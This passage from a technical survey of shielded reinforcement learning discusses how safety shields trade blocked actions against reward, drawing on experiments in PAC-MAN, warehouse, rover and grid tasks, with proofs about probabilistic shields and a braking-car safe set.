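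The remaining lead still includes the effect of episodes that end early because a ghost catches the agent. This effect is clearest in the largest maze, where both win rates round to zero, so the penalties cancel out. The shielded agent still scored about 470 points more there, probably because it survived longer and ate more dots.

The unshielded agent is also a weak baseline. It learned from only three features: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision with a ghost was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. Jansen and colleagues describe the resulting policies as "basic reflex controllers". The shield looked ten steps ahead. The table shows that a shield can help a learner that can barely anticipate danger, but not how much reward a player who could anticipate the ghosts would lose under the same shield.

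Looking ten steps ahead is not enough when there are many ghosts. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, the shield can't stop PAC-MAN from being surrounded before it finishes the maze. By the time the ten-step risks reflect the trap, every available action may be dangerous. Looking further ahead takes more computation, and the ten-step shield for the largest maze already took about five and a half hours to compute on a single processor core.

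In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) reduce this computation by calculating risks during the game, and only for situations that could come up next. They applied the same relative rule to a two-player version of *Snake*, in which the players steer snakes through corridors to collect apples. While a snake travels along one corridor, the shield computes the risks for the next junction. This took less than a second for horizons of up to 17 steps, but the time grew exponentially with the horizon.

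With a horizon of 15, the shielded agent won about 96% of its games after training and lost none through a collision, while the unshielded agent won 54%. The score counts only apples and wins, with no penalty for collisions. However, the learner's only feature was the distance to the next apple, so the unshielded agent could not detect the other snake. Much of the gap may come from the information built into the shield, which a better learner could have used without one.

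### A warehouse with a partial shield

Jansen and colleagues also tested a forklift that collects packages from shelves and brings them to a warehouse exit. Other forklifts share the corridors, some of which are too narrow for two vehicles to pass. The agent earns 20 points for each package it loads and another 20 for each one it delivers. As in PAC-MAN, it loses 1 point for each step, earns 500 for finishing the task, and loses 500 for a collision, which ends the episode.

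This time the team varied how many crossings the shield covered, starting with those nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. A second version of the paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), gives all the results. The last column below adds back the collision penalties, which are estimated from the win rates.

| Crossings shielded | Score | Win rate | Score without collision penalties |
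|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 16% | about 234 |
| 2 | −27.6 | 31% | about 317 |
| 4 | 303 | 59% | about 508 |
| 8 | 420 | 71% | about 565 |

Each additional shielded crossing took some choices away from the agent, but the score rose, even without the penalties. The gains became smaller as the shield moved away from the busy exit, and covering more than eight crossings had very little further effect. Part of the remaining gain again comes from episodes lasting longer because the forklift didn't crash. As in PAC-MAN, these are averages over 300 training episodes with a simple learner.

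Neither the PAC-MAN nor the warehouse experiments compare different values of δ, and the papers don't report the value used. The tables therefore show the benefit of having a shield but give little evidence of how much reward is lost if the shield is too strict. The shields also had a mechanism that relaxed them during the run, which makes it even harder to judge the reward lost at any particular setting.

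### Relaxing the shield when progress stops

Jansen and colleagues call this mechanism iterative weakening. If the agent's progress on its task stalls, the shield lowers δ slightly, which permits some additional actions. Once the agent makes progress again, the shield restores δ to its original value. The shield stores the risk of every action in a table, so it can apply a new δ without recomputing anything.

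Suppose PAC-MAN can reach the last dots only through an action with a risk of 0.05, while the safest action has a risk of 0.01. With δ = 0.5, the shield permits risks of up to 0.02, so it blocks the action that leads to the dots. Lowering δ in steps of 0.1 raises the limit to 0.025, then 0.033, then 0.05, which permits the action. PAC-MAN therefore does not get stuck permanently, and the shield stays strict the rest of the time.

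The drawback is that δ is no longer the maximum risk the shield permits. The limit now depends on how well the task is going, and it loosens when the agent has run out of safer ways to earn reward. In some of these cases, the agent may have stopped because every way forward is dangerous. The designer also has to define progress correctly. For example, a forklift waiting for another vehicle to clear a narrow corridor may look stuck even though it is right to wait.

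Lowering δ to weaken the shield works especially badly in states where a zero-risk action exists. Every positive δ blocks all risky actions there, so lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 changes nothing. At δ = 0, the shield permits every action, including one that leads to certain capture. An absolute threshold would let the designer raise the allowed risk gradually in such a state, for instance from 0 to 1% and then to 2%.

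Iterative weakening may also make learning less reliable. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that learning algorithms which converge without a shield also converge with one, as long as the shield's restrictions don't change over time. Iterative weakening breaks that condition, because the shield may later allow an action that it once blocked in the same state. The article does allow for changing thresholds, but with the opposite trigger, where the shield relaxes as the agent becomes more proficient and tightens when the agent learns behaviour that brings it close to unsafe regions. That rule would not help an agent stuck behind a strict shield unless the agent first improved at the task in some other way.

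## A five-state example: why no probabilistic shield is both safe and maximally permissive

A shield that limits the total risk of a run, not only the risk of each action, has to permit some risks and block others. This choice can determine how much reward the agent earns.

### Three rules for one risky action

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. An agent acts for four steps, and the probability of a violation during that time must not exceed 10%. Any policy that takes the risky action B at most once meets this requirement, and action A is the cautious alternative. The agent has survived the first step and now wants to take B. A shield could follow one of three rules:

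1. Allow B, because the agent can still meet the requirement by taking A from then on.
2. Allow B only if the agent did not take it in the first step.
3. Never allow B.

Suppose B earns 3 points and causes a violation 10% of the time, while A earns 1 point and never causes a violation. A violation ends the run, but the agent keeps the points for that step.

| Rule | Highest possible risk | Highest expected reward |
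|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 10.3 |
| 2 | 10% | 6 |
| 3 | 0% | 4 |

The best safe policy takes A three times and then B, earning 6. No safe policy can earn more because each use of B adds 10% to the risk, so the requirement allows only one use on average. Rule 2 has no blocking cost here, and rule 3 has a blocking cost of 2. Rule 1 lets the agent earn more than 6, but only by breaking the requirement.

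The article nevertheless adopts rule 1, the absolute threshold rule, on the grounds that rule 2 tends to be conservative and hard to compute, and that it blocks actions because of earlier risks that did no harm. Whether blocking actions for that reason is a fault depends on what the operator wants to limit. If the 10% limit applies to the whole mission, the shield has to count earlier risks even if they did no harm, because ignoring them lets the total climb to 34%. Rule 3 works in this example, but it would leave the agent with no action where every action carries some risk, even if a safe policy exists.

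For an agent that doesn't randomise, rule 2 is both safe and maximally permissive in this chain of steps. The run so far includes every risk the agent has taken, so the shield needs no other information. This no longer holds once chance can send the agent down different branches.

### The proof

Heck and colleagues use a process with five states: a start, a left branch, a right branch, a good end and a bad end. From the start, chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability. In each branch the agent chooses between a safe action, which leads to the good end, and a fatal one, which leads to the bad end. The permitted risk is 0.5, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple. Four policies are possible without randomising:

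| Action on the left | Action on the right | Risk | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0 | yes |
| fatal | safe | 0.5 | yes |
| safe | fatal | 0.5 | yes |
| fatal | fatal | 1 | no |

Suppose some shield is both safe and maximally permissive, and the agent it monitors would take the fatal action in both branches. When the agent reaches the left branch and proposes the fatal action, the shield either blocks or allows it.

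If the shield blocks the fatal action on the left, it also blocks an agent that takes the fatal action on the left but the safe one on the right, because on the left this agent produces the same run and the same proposal. But this agent's policy is within the limit, so the shield isn't maximally permissive.

If the shield allows the fatal action on the left, it must block it on the right, or the total risk would be 1. It then blocks an agent that takes the fatal action only on the right, even though that agent's policy is also within the limit. Whatever the shield does on the left, it cannot be both safe and maximally permissive.

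Better memory doesn't help, because the shield would need information about what the agent would have done in the branch that didn't occur, and the run doesn't contain it. The conflict between safety and maximal permissiveness would disappear if the permitted risk were zero.

Heck and colleagues prove the theorem for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1. For a limit of 10%, each branch could occur with probability 10%, while the other 80% of runs end harmlessly. Allowing the fatal action in one branch then gives a total risk of 10%, and allowing it in both gives 20%. For a limit of 90%, those other 80% of runs could instead end fatally whatever the shield does, which raises the two totals to 90% and 100%.

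An agent that randomises can create the branches itself. In the four-step chain, suppose it tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B in the first step. If it then takes B in the second step only after taking A, the total risk is 10%. If it takes B in the second step only after taking B in the first, the total risk is 9.5%. Both policies are safe, but taking B in the second step in either case gives a total risk of 14.5%.

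### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield can still base its decisions on the run so far if it makes an assumption about how the agent would have acted in the branches that did not occur. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible, and a pessimistic one, which assumes it would have acted as dangerously as possible.

The optimistic shield adds up the incurred risk. In each step it compares the lowest achievable probability of a violation before and after the agent's choice:

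incurred risk = Σ (probability of the run up to that step) × (lowest risk after the choice − lowest risk before it)

The budget is the permitted risk minus the lowest risk at the start, which the agent can't avoid. As long as the sum stays within the budget, the shield doesn't change the agent's choices. After that, it permits only the safest actions.

The pessimistic shield adds up the incurred safety, which measures how far the agent's choices have lowered the highest possible risk:

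incurred safety = Σ (probability of the run up to that step) × (highest risk before the choice − highest risk after it)

The shield permits only the safest actions until this sum reaches the highest risk at the start minus the permitted risk. After that, even always choosing the riskiest actions would keep the total risk within the permitted risk.

Heck and colleagues work through an example with three states in a row and a permitted risk of 0.2.

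| State | Lowest possible risk | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.271 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the first state, the agent chooses between a risky action and a harmless one with equal probability. The risky action causes a violation 10% of the time and otherwise leads to the second state, while the harmless action always leads to the second state.

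The lowest risk after this choice is 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145, so the incurred risk is 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045. The budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the optimistic shield allows the coin toss.

The highest risk after the choice is 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19) + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305, so the incurred safety is 0.271 − 0.2305 = 0.0405. The pessimistic shield requires 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071, so it blocks the coin toss and makes the agent take the harmless action.

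The two shields disagree because the total risk depends on what the agent does in the second state. It is 14.5% if the agent is careful there and about 23% if it is not. An agent that takes the harmless action outright has an incurred safety of 0.081, and the pessimistic shield then stops interfering because the total risk can no longer exceed 19%.

In the five-state process, neither shield is both safe and maximally permissive. The fatal action has an incurred risk of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in each branch, which is exactly the budget. The optimistic shield therefore allows it in both branches, for a total risk of 1. The pessimistic shield blocks it in both, although the agent could take it in one and stay within the budget.

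### Saturated shields

A third kind of shield lies between these two. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the five-state process, one saturated shield allows the fatal action only on the left and another allows it only on the right. There are infinitely many more, because for any p between 0 and 1, a shield can let the agent take the fatal action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right.

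| Shield | Safety guarantee | Permissiveness guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | what happens on any one run fits some safe policy | allows every safe policy |
| Pessimistic | every shielded policy is safe | blocks a choice only if the agent's choices on this run fit some unsafe policy |
| Saturated | every shielded policy is safe | no safe shield allows everything it allows and more |

The relative threshold rule of Jansen and colleagues guarantees none of these in general, not even the weaker properties in the table.

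A saturated shield exists for every finite process and every permitted risk, but the general proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no method for finding one. Every saturated shield allows everything the pessimistic shield allows. The optimistic shield is the least permissive shield that allows everything that at least one saturated shield allows.

No saturated shield is more permissive than another, so a designer cannot use permissiveness to choose between them. However, they can have very different effects on reward. Suppose the safe action earns 1 point in either branch, while the fatal action earns 10 on the left and 2 on the right before the violation. The table shows the best reward an agent can earn under each shield. The best safe policy takes the fatal action only on the left and earns 5.5.

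| Shield | Best reward | Highest risk | Blocking cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Saturated, fatal action allowed on the right | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Saturated, fatal action allowed on the left | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Optimistic | 6 | 1 | −0.5 |

If the two payoffs are swapped, the other saturated shield earns more reward. A designer who builds the shield from the safety requirement alone can't tell which one suits the task. In this example, choosing the wrong one loses almost as much reward as using the pessimistic shield, even though the wrong one is as permissive as a safe shield can be.

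### Building a shield from recorded behaviour

Heck and colleagues also build safe shields from a record of what an agent tried to do. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then consider the recorded choices one at a time, each together with the run that led to it. They allow a choice if the shield would stay within the permitted risk even under the worst policy it would then allow. Otherwise, the shield keeps blocking it. With more data, the shield approaches a saturated one.

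The shield depends on the order in which actions enter the record. In the five-state process, the first fatal action in the record uses up the whole allowance, so the shield permanently blocks the other. If the agent went right first, it gets the shield worth 1.5 points instead of the one worth 5.5. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the choices that enter early, because less useful ones can keep out better ones later, but their construction doesn't use the reward.

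An offline version works from a finished record, while an online version adds to the shield after every episode. The online version blocks each new risky choice until at least the next episode. Updating the shield in the middle of an episode would be unsafe, because in the five-state process the shield would then allow the fatal action in whichever branch the agent had just entered, and the total risk would be 1.

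The researchers tested these shields on a 5×3 corridor with slippery cells and a pit, two drone delivery grids, and a power management task in which a device serves requests until its battery runs out. The table shows the results for an agent that pursued only its reward when the permitted risk was 20%. Each entry gives the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed during the first 50 steps, followed by the resulting risk.

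| Shield | Corridor | Power management | Small drone grid | Large drone grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 12.5% | 100%, 47.9% | 100%, 24.0% | 100%, 91.2% |
| Zero-risk | 2%, 0% | 77%, 0% | 21%, 0% | 16%, 0% |
| Pessimistic | 2%, 0% | 77%, 0% | 21%, 0% | 16%, 0% |
| Offline | 97%, 12.5% | 91%, 9.7% | 66%, 20.0% | 74%, 20.0% |
| Online | 94%, 12.5% | 87%, 6.2% | 54%, 16.0% | 73%, 19.7% |
| Offline, without memory | 74%, 12.5% | 92%, 15.5% | 24%, 5.4% | 16%, 0% |
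| Fixed margin above the lowest risk | 74%, 12.5% | 100%, 47.9% | 100%, 24.0% | 92%, 13.9% |
| Optimistic | 100%, 12.5% | 100%, 16.5% | 100%, 24.2% | 97%, 58.6% |

The last two shields don't guarantee the 20% limit, and both exceeded it in some tasks. The pessimistic shield was safe but hardly differed from the zero-risk shield. The relative threshold rule matched the zero-risk shield in every task, because each task had a policy with no risk.

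In the corridor, the agent's own risk of 12.5% was already within the limit, so nothing needed to be blocked. The zero-risk shield still blocked 98% of the agent's choices. That leaves only one unblocked step out of 50, so the agent probably got stuck and kept proposing the same blocked move. If so, the 98% reflects a single obstacle that the agent met many times.

The offline shield allowed far more choices than the zero-risk shield in three of the four tasks, but this advantage depends on a high risk limit. On the small drone grid, it allowed 66% of choices at a risk limit of 20%, but only 26% at 5% and 22% at 1%. The zero-risk shield allowed 21%.

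Memory helped most on the drone grids. On the large grid, the offline shield without memory allowed no more than the zero-risk shield. Memory can also make a shield less permissive, because a shield that stores whole runs has no information about runs it hasn't seen. On the small grid with a 20% limit, the offline shield with memory allowed 72% of a randomly moving agent's choices, while the one without memory allowed 81%.

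The constructed shields need more computation, but a manageable amount. On a single processor core, with the simulation included, the zero-risk shield handled 2,200 to 2,900 choices a second, the offline shield 1,600 to 2,300, and the online shield 700 to 1,800. The constructed shields used up to about 430 megabytes of additional memory, compared with less than 15 for the others. Each offline shield was built from a million recorded steps, although in most tasks it was close to its final permissiveness after 40,000. Long episodes slow the online shield. On the small drone grid, its speed fell from 2,200 choices a second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes.

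Heck and colleagues report no task rewards, so the experiments don't show whether the additional choices increased the agent's reward. In the corridor, the most promising case, the offline shield barely interfered with an agent that pursued only reward.

### Permissive controller synthesis

Older work handles the same problem by choosing one set of permitted actions in advance and scoring it. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) compute controllers that offer several actions in each state. The requirement must hold whichever of these actions the agent takes and whatever its opponent does. This is a stricter form of rule 2 of the thought experiment, because these controllers have no memory and must settle every conflict in advance.

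In one example, a robot moves between four locations, and a second robot may get in its way when it heads east. The expected number of moves to the destination must not exceed 5. Going south and then east takes 3.5 moves on average, and going east and then south takes 5. An ordinary method returns only the faster route. The permissive controller allows the robot to start by going either south or east, so it still has an alternative if one becomes unavailable.

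The designer compares controllers by assigning a penalty to each blocked action, and a solver searches for the controller with the lowest total. In the five-state process with equal penalties, blocking the fatal action on the left gives the same total as blocking it on the right. If the designer knows that the left yields more reward and raises the penalty for blocking the action there, the solver blocks it on the right. Penalties can therefore build knowledge of the task into the shield, which permissiveness alone can't do.

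Dräger and colleagues also let the controller choose at random which actions to offer, and prove that this can lower the penalties. Suppose the permitted risk in the five-state process is 0.25. A fixed controller has to block both fatal actions, because either one alone brings the risk to 0.5. A randomised controller can offer the left-hand fatal action half the time, which keeps the risk at 0.25. Finding the best controller of either kind is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. But the solver improves its answer gradually, so the designer can stop it early and still have a safe controller.

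Often the designer doesn't know the rewards in advance. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, consider a robot that must avoid a janitor who wanders at random. Each move has a cost that depends on the floor surface, and the robot learns the cost of a surface only by driving over it.

They found a conflict like the one in the five-state process. In their example, the agent has two actions in each of two states, and the permitted risk is 0.3. Three of the four combinations are safe, but the fourth has a risk of 0.36. Together, the three safe combinations use every action, so a controller without memory that permits all three also permits the fourth. Memory would solve the problem in their example, because the agent makes the two choices one after the other. It would not help in the five-state process, where the agent makes only one of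 the two choices in any run.

Listing all conflicts isn't practical either. Junges and colleagues describe a process in which any half of the risky actions together exceed the limit, while any smaller number stays within it. With 20 risky actions, there are 184,756 minimal conflicts.

Their method therefore tries one safe controller after another:

1. A solver computes a controller that permits only safe policies.
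2. The robot learns the cheapest policy that this controller permits.
3. The solver rules out that policy and computes a new controller.
4. The process repeats until the cost is low enough, or until known lower bounds on the costs show that no safe policy can do better.

In the five-state process, the robot might first get the controller worth 1.5 points and later the one worth 5.5. The reward lost to blocking, measured against the best safe policy without memory, eventually falls to zero. This takes repeated rounds of learning, possibly many.

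### Letting the agent divide the risk

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid these repeated rounds by letting the learner itself decide where to spend the permitted risk. They add a number to each state, the safety level, which limits the probability of a violation from that point on. The starting level is the permitted risk. With every action, the agent also sets a level for each state that could come next, subject to two conditions:

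- The average of the next levels, weighted by their probabilities, must not exceed the current level.
- No level may be lower than the lowest achievable risk in its state.

In the five-state process, the agent starts with a level of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the left branch and 0 to the right, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. It may then take the fatal action only if it arrives on the left. It could also assign the levels the other way round, but not 1 to both. Since the learner sees the rewards, it can learn that the left branch gives more reward.

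This doesn't contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues, which concerns shields that must assess an agent from a single run. Here, the agent commits to what it will do in every branch before the random outcome occurs.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that chooses actions and levels from the current state and level keeps the total risk within the limit, both during and after training. If the shield uses the exact lowest risks, the best policy under it is also a best safe policy for the original task, so blocking actions loses no reward. In practice, the shield uses upper bounds on those risks. As the bounds tighten, the best reward under the shield approaches that of the best safe policy, provided some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

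These guarantees assume a finite process and a correct model of everything that affects safety. The agent also has to learn how to set the levels, which enlarges the problem and can slow learning.

The researchers tested the method in six environments with permitted risks between 0.1% and 5%. They combined it with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and compared the combination with unshielded PPO and two constrained learning methods, PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization. They reported the results as learning curves.

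| Environment | Permitted risk | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Two grids with bombs and coloured goal zones | 5% | reward of 1 or almost 1, the maximum |
| Two grids with lava | 1% | reward of 1 or almost 1, but much slower learning |
| Media streaming | 0.1% | reward improves but stays below 0 |
| PAC-MAN with one ghost | 1% | more reward than the two constrained methods |

The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in all six. In the lava grids, the fastest route to the goal runs through the lava, and unshielded PPO found it immediately. The shielded agent had to find a bridge in one grid and a way around the lava in the other. It took longer to learn but eventually earned almost the same reward.

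That result is weaker evidence than it looks because these grids, like the lava grid in MiniGridSafe, have no penalty for extra steps. In the streaming task, the agent loses a point whenever its buffer is empty, and it may use the fast download setting in at most half of the 40 steps. The paper describes this as a trade-off between safety and reward, so the safety requirement itself probably causes at least part of the remaining loss.

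The two constrained methods appeared to learn the safety limit, but neither found a good policy in every environment. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that these methods converge slowly when the requirement is very strict. They did not test a simpler shield, such as one with an absolute threshold. Their experiments show that an agent can learn to divide its own risk and still earn a high reward, but they don't measure how much more it earns than an agent whose shield divides the risk for it.

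## A refuelling task with hidden state: when a shield keeps the agent from its goal

Most of the shields described so far receive the agent's exact state. The corridor robot whose sensor confused cells 3 and 4 was an exception, and its shield made it wait twice as long for its parcel. Many robots have only rough readings of their position or battery level. A zero-risk shield must then block every action that would be unsafe in at least one state consistent with those readings, which can keep the agent from reaching its goal in time.

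### Safe in every possible state

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation instead of the state itself, and several states may produce the same observation. The shield therefore keeps a list of the states the agent could be in, called the belief support. After each step, it computes which states the last action could have led to from those on the list, then removes any that don't fit the new observation. This requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

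Suppose a delivery robot can take a lift that stops at random on one of two floors. The floors look the same, and the robot must leave the lift to the left or right.

| Floor | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | exit | open shaft |
| Upper | open shaft | exit |

Each floor has a safe action, but neither action is safe on both floors. Once the robot is in the lift, the shield can't permit either action, so it must keep the robot out of the lift and send it up a slow ramp instead.

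Suppose a delivery earns 10 points by lift and 4 by ramp, and a fall earns nothing. A robot that takes the lift and guesses the floor earns 5 on average. A shield that bans falling limits the robot to the ramp, so it earns 1 point less. If the robot could read a floor number, it could take the lift safely and earn 10, which is 6 more than it earns by ramp. No shield can recover those 6 points while the floors look the same, because even the best safe policy can use only what the robot observes.

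In *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) apply the idea of a winning region to these lists. A list is winning if a single policy, using only the agent's observations, meets the requirement from every state on it. The shield permits an action only if every list that could result is also winning. They prove that a winning list stays winning when states are removed, since the same policy still works. More information therefore never makes a maximally permissive shield stricter.

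Sometimes the agent can get the missing information itself. Junges and colleagues describe a maze in which three cells look alike. The goal lies south of the middle one, and traps lie south of the other two. An agent that can't tell which cell it is in must not go south. It can go north first, where the surroundings differ, and then find its way to the middle cell, so the uncertainty adds a few steps but doesn't keep it from the goal.

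### A rover with a small tank

Carr, Junges and colleagues tested such shields on six grid tasks in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022). In one task, Refuel, a rover has to cross a 6×6 grid from one corner to another while avoiding an obstacle on the diagonal. Its tank holds 8 units of fuel, and every move uses some. The rover can fill up at special stations, but its movement is uncertain and its readings of position and fuel are noisy. It earns 10 points for reaching the goal, and nothing else affects its score. A collision or an empty tank ends the episode.

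It makes sense to require zero risk of running out of fuel. As *Stochastic Shortest Path with Energy Constraints in POMDPs* (2016) points out, a robot with an empty battery can no longer act, so its energy must stay positive in every run. A rover that has enough fuel on average would still get stranded on some trips.

In these tasks the rover must also reach the goal with probability 1, though without a time limit. The shield therefore blocks moves into safe places from which the rover could no longer be sure of arriving. It can't force the rover to make progress, since a rover that keeps driving back to the station breaks no rule. Carr and colleagues guarantee arrival for any agent that keeps trying all its permitted actions, but they give no upper bound on the number of steps.

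In Refuel, the shield makes the rover turn back and recharge just before it could get too far from a station. Noisy readings and uncertain movement both make it turn back earlier. Suppose the rover is 2 cells from the only station and still far from the goal, and each move uses 1 unit of energy. A move forward usually covers one cell but occasionally two, while a move back always covers one. The rover must get back to the station with at least 1 unit left. A move forward could leave it 4 cells away, where it would need 5 units, so it must have 6 before making that move.

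| Fuel in the tank | Gauge reading | Move forward | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | "5 or 6" | blocked | an exact gauge |
| 6 | exact | permitted | |
| 5 | exact | blocked | reliable one-cell moves, or accepting some risk |

Missing information causes the block in the first row, so better sensing would remove it. In the last row, the rover's fuel level is known but its next move is still uncertain, and the zero-risk requirement causes a block that no sensor can remove.

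### Short and long episodes

Carr and colleagues varied the maximum length of an episode in Refuel. When episodes were very short, the unshielded agent could do better. In many of them, though not all, it reached the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty tank and relying on its moves turning out well. The shielded agent had to turn back for fuel and might never reach the goal. The difference shrank as episodes got longer, because the shielded agent could recharge and try again until its moves turned out well.

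A calculation with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose the shielded rover finishes its first attempt at step 20 and then makes another every 10 steps, each with a 30% chance of success. It arrives in none of the 13-step episodes, 30% of the 20-step ones, 66% of the 40-step ones and 96% of the 100-step ones. A rover that always risks the trip on its first tank might arrive 60% of the time, however long the episode.

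The rover is not penalised for running out of fuel or taking longer, so its average reward is 10 times the share of episodes in which it arrives. The shielded rover's loss in short episodes is therefore a loss of task reward. As in the lava grids, the lack of a time penalty helps this loss disappear in long episodes.

The shield does not seem to have been stricter than necessary for its model. This grid has about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ possible lists of states, and Junges and colleagues searched for the winning ones piece by piece. This method can miss some, but its results matched the full winning region wherever they could also compute that region. They could do so for the grid that Carr and colleagues used, where the exact computation took 219 seconds and the faster method took 6. The loss in short episodes therefore comes from the combination of the zero-risk requirement and the noisy readings.

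Carr and colleagues don't report results for the short episodes with exact readings, so it is unknown how much of the loss better sensors would recover. Exact readings would let the rover travel farther before turning back. Also, if a lucky move has guaranteed that the rover can reach the goal, a shield with exact readings can permit the final stretch, while one with noisy readings may still have to block it. But if the rover needs a lucky move that hasn't happened yet, the shield would have to accept some risk to let it go on.

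Carr and colleagues mention that a shield can also guarantee arrival within a fixed number of steps. However, no shield can guarantee arrival within 13 steps unless some policy is certain to arrive in that time.

### Five tasks in which the shield did little harm

The other tasks show mostly benefits. Apart from Evade, where episodes could last 350 steps, the standard limit was 100.

| Task | What the agent must do | Points | Time to compute the shield |
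|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | leave a maze of traps from an uncertain starting cell | exit +1,000, trap −1,000, step −1 | 2 s |
| Avoid | reach the far corner without being caught by patrols | goal +1,000, caught −1,000, step −1 | 167 s |
| Intercept | meet a robot before it leaves the grid | meeting +1,000, escape −1,000, step −1 | 116 s |
| Evade | reach a door ahead of a faster robot | door +10 | 142 s |
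| Rocks | collect a valuable rock and deliver it | collection +10, delivery +10, dangerous rock −10 | 19 s |

The team used five learning algorithms: REINFORCE, DQN, double DQN, PPO and a version of soft actor-critic with memory. They trained REINFORCE for 5,000 episodes and the others for 100,000 steps. Shielded agents generally learned faster, although DQN and double DQN still struggled to find the best policy. The shield also raised REINFORCE's average reward across the tasks.

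Much of the speedup comes from the agent surviving long enough to find the reward. In Obstacle, an agent moving at random crashes after about 12 steps. With the shield it can't crash, and it reaches the exit after about 47 steps on average.

An unshielded learner weighs the states it might be in against one another, whereas the shield guards against the worst of them. In one Obstacle run, an agent that could have been in any of several cells estimated the value of going south at 784 and of going west at 733. It went south twice and hit a trap. The shield would have prevented the collision even if going south was better on average.

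The penalties in most of these tasks exaggerate the shield's advantage, as they did in PAC-MAN. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) avoids this problem by reporting the share of successful runs in Refuel, Obstacle, Evade and Intercept. After training, shielded agents succeeded in 95% of runs and unshielded ones in 40%. The same paper builds shields for larger grids by dividing each grid into quarters, each with its own partial shield. On a 16×16 Refuel grid this took 860 seconds, while the ordinary method had not finished after more than a day. Each partial shield relies on cautious assumptions about how the agent enters its quarter, which can make it stricter. Agents under the divided shields succeeded in 75% of runs during training, instead of 90%, but reached the same 95% afterwards.

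In the PAC-MAN and *Snake* experiments, the shield had information that the learner lacked, which made the shield's benefit hard to judge. In Obstacle, Carr and colleagues tested whether such information alone could explain the benefit. They gave an unshielded agent its observation, the list of possible states and the list of actions the shield would permit. It still did worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation, so in that task blocking actions had a benefit that the extra information didn't provide.

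But hidden state was a major obstacle to learning. When Carr and colleagues let the agents see the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield.

In Evade, the shield made little difference to the trained agent. When the agent moved at random, the shield only raised the share of episodes that reached the door from about 1% to 8%. The shield often blocked nothing, and the collisions it did prevent were very unlikely, so an unshielded agent that took the risk rarely collided. When the shield did block a move, there was often another just as good. The agent can also use a turn to scan the whole grid. In one run, the shield blocked both south and east, and the agent scanned, which shortened the list of possible states.

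### Switching the shield off

A shield that speeds up early training but later holds the agent back could be removed partway through training. Carr and colleagues trained REINFORCE agents with a shield for 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of episodes with a violation, averaged over the six tasks.

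| Setting | During 5,000 training episodes | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

When the shield was switched off suddenly, the agents still earned more than those that had never had one, because they had already found the rewards. But they had relied on the shield to stop their mistakes and now had to learn which actions were unsafe. When the shield was switched off gradually, the agents experienced the consequences of a few unsafe actions while it still blocked most of them, and their reward stayed close to that of agents with a permanent shield.

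Removing the shield also removes the guarantee that no episode contains a violation. Safety then depends on the agent's learned behaviour, which may fail in situations it has rarely encountered. Carr and colleagues say in their abstract that the agents "remain safe after initial learning", but even with the gradual method, five violations occurred after training. They suggest removing a shield where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical to safety.

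The agents in this experiment kept their lists of possible states after the shield was removed, so the only change was that no actions were blocked. Their average reward did not rise noticeably above that of the permanently shielded agents. Either the shield was reducing their reward only slightly by then, or they had adopted its cautious routes and no longer explored riskier ones. Short Refuel episodes would be a better test, because an agent without a shield can gain reward in them by taking a risk that the shield forbids.

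## A braking car: the cost of safe sets that are too small

A car's position and speed can take any value, so a computer can't mark the dangerous states one by one as it does in a grid world. An engineer has to describe the safe set with a formula or an approximation instead. If the described set is smaller than the largest safe set, the filter slows the car in places where the car could safely have kept going.

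### Stopping before an obstacle

A car approaches an obstacle at distance d with speed v. Its brakes can reduce the speed by b metres per second every second, so the car needs v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is v/2, which gives a stopping distance of v²/(2b). The car can stop in time if

v²/(2b) ≤ d.

The states that meet this condition form a safe set. Under full braking, each metre the car travels reduces both the distance to the obstacle and the stopping distance by one metre, so a car that meets the condition can keep meeting it by braking. If the car can't steer around the obstacle, this is also the largest safe set, because a car that violates the condition will crash even under full braking.

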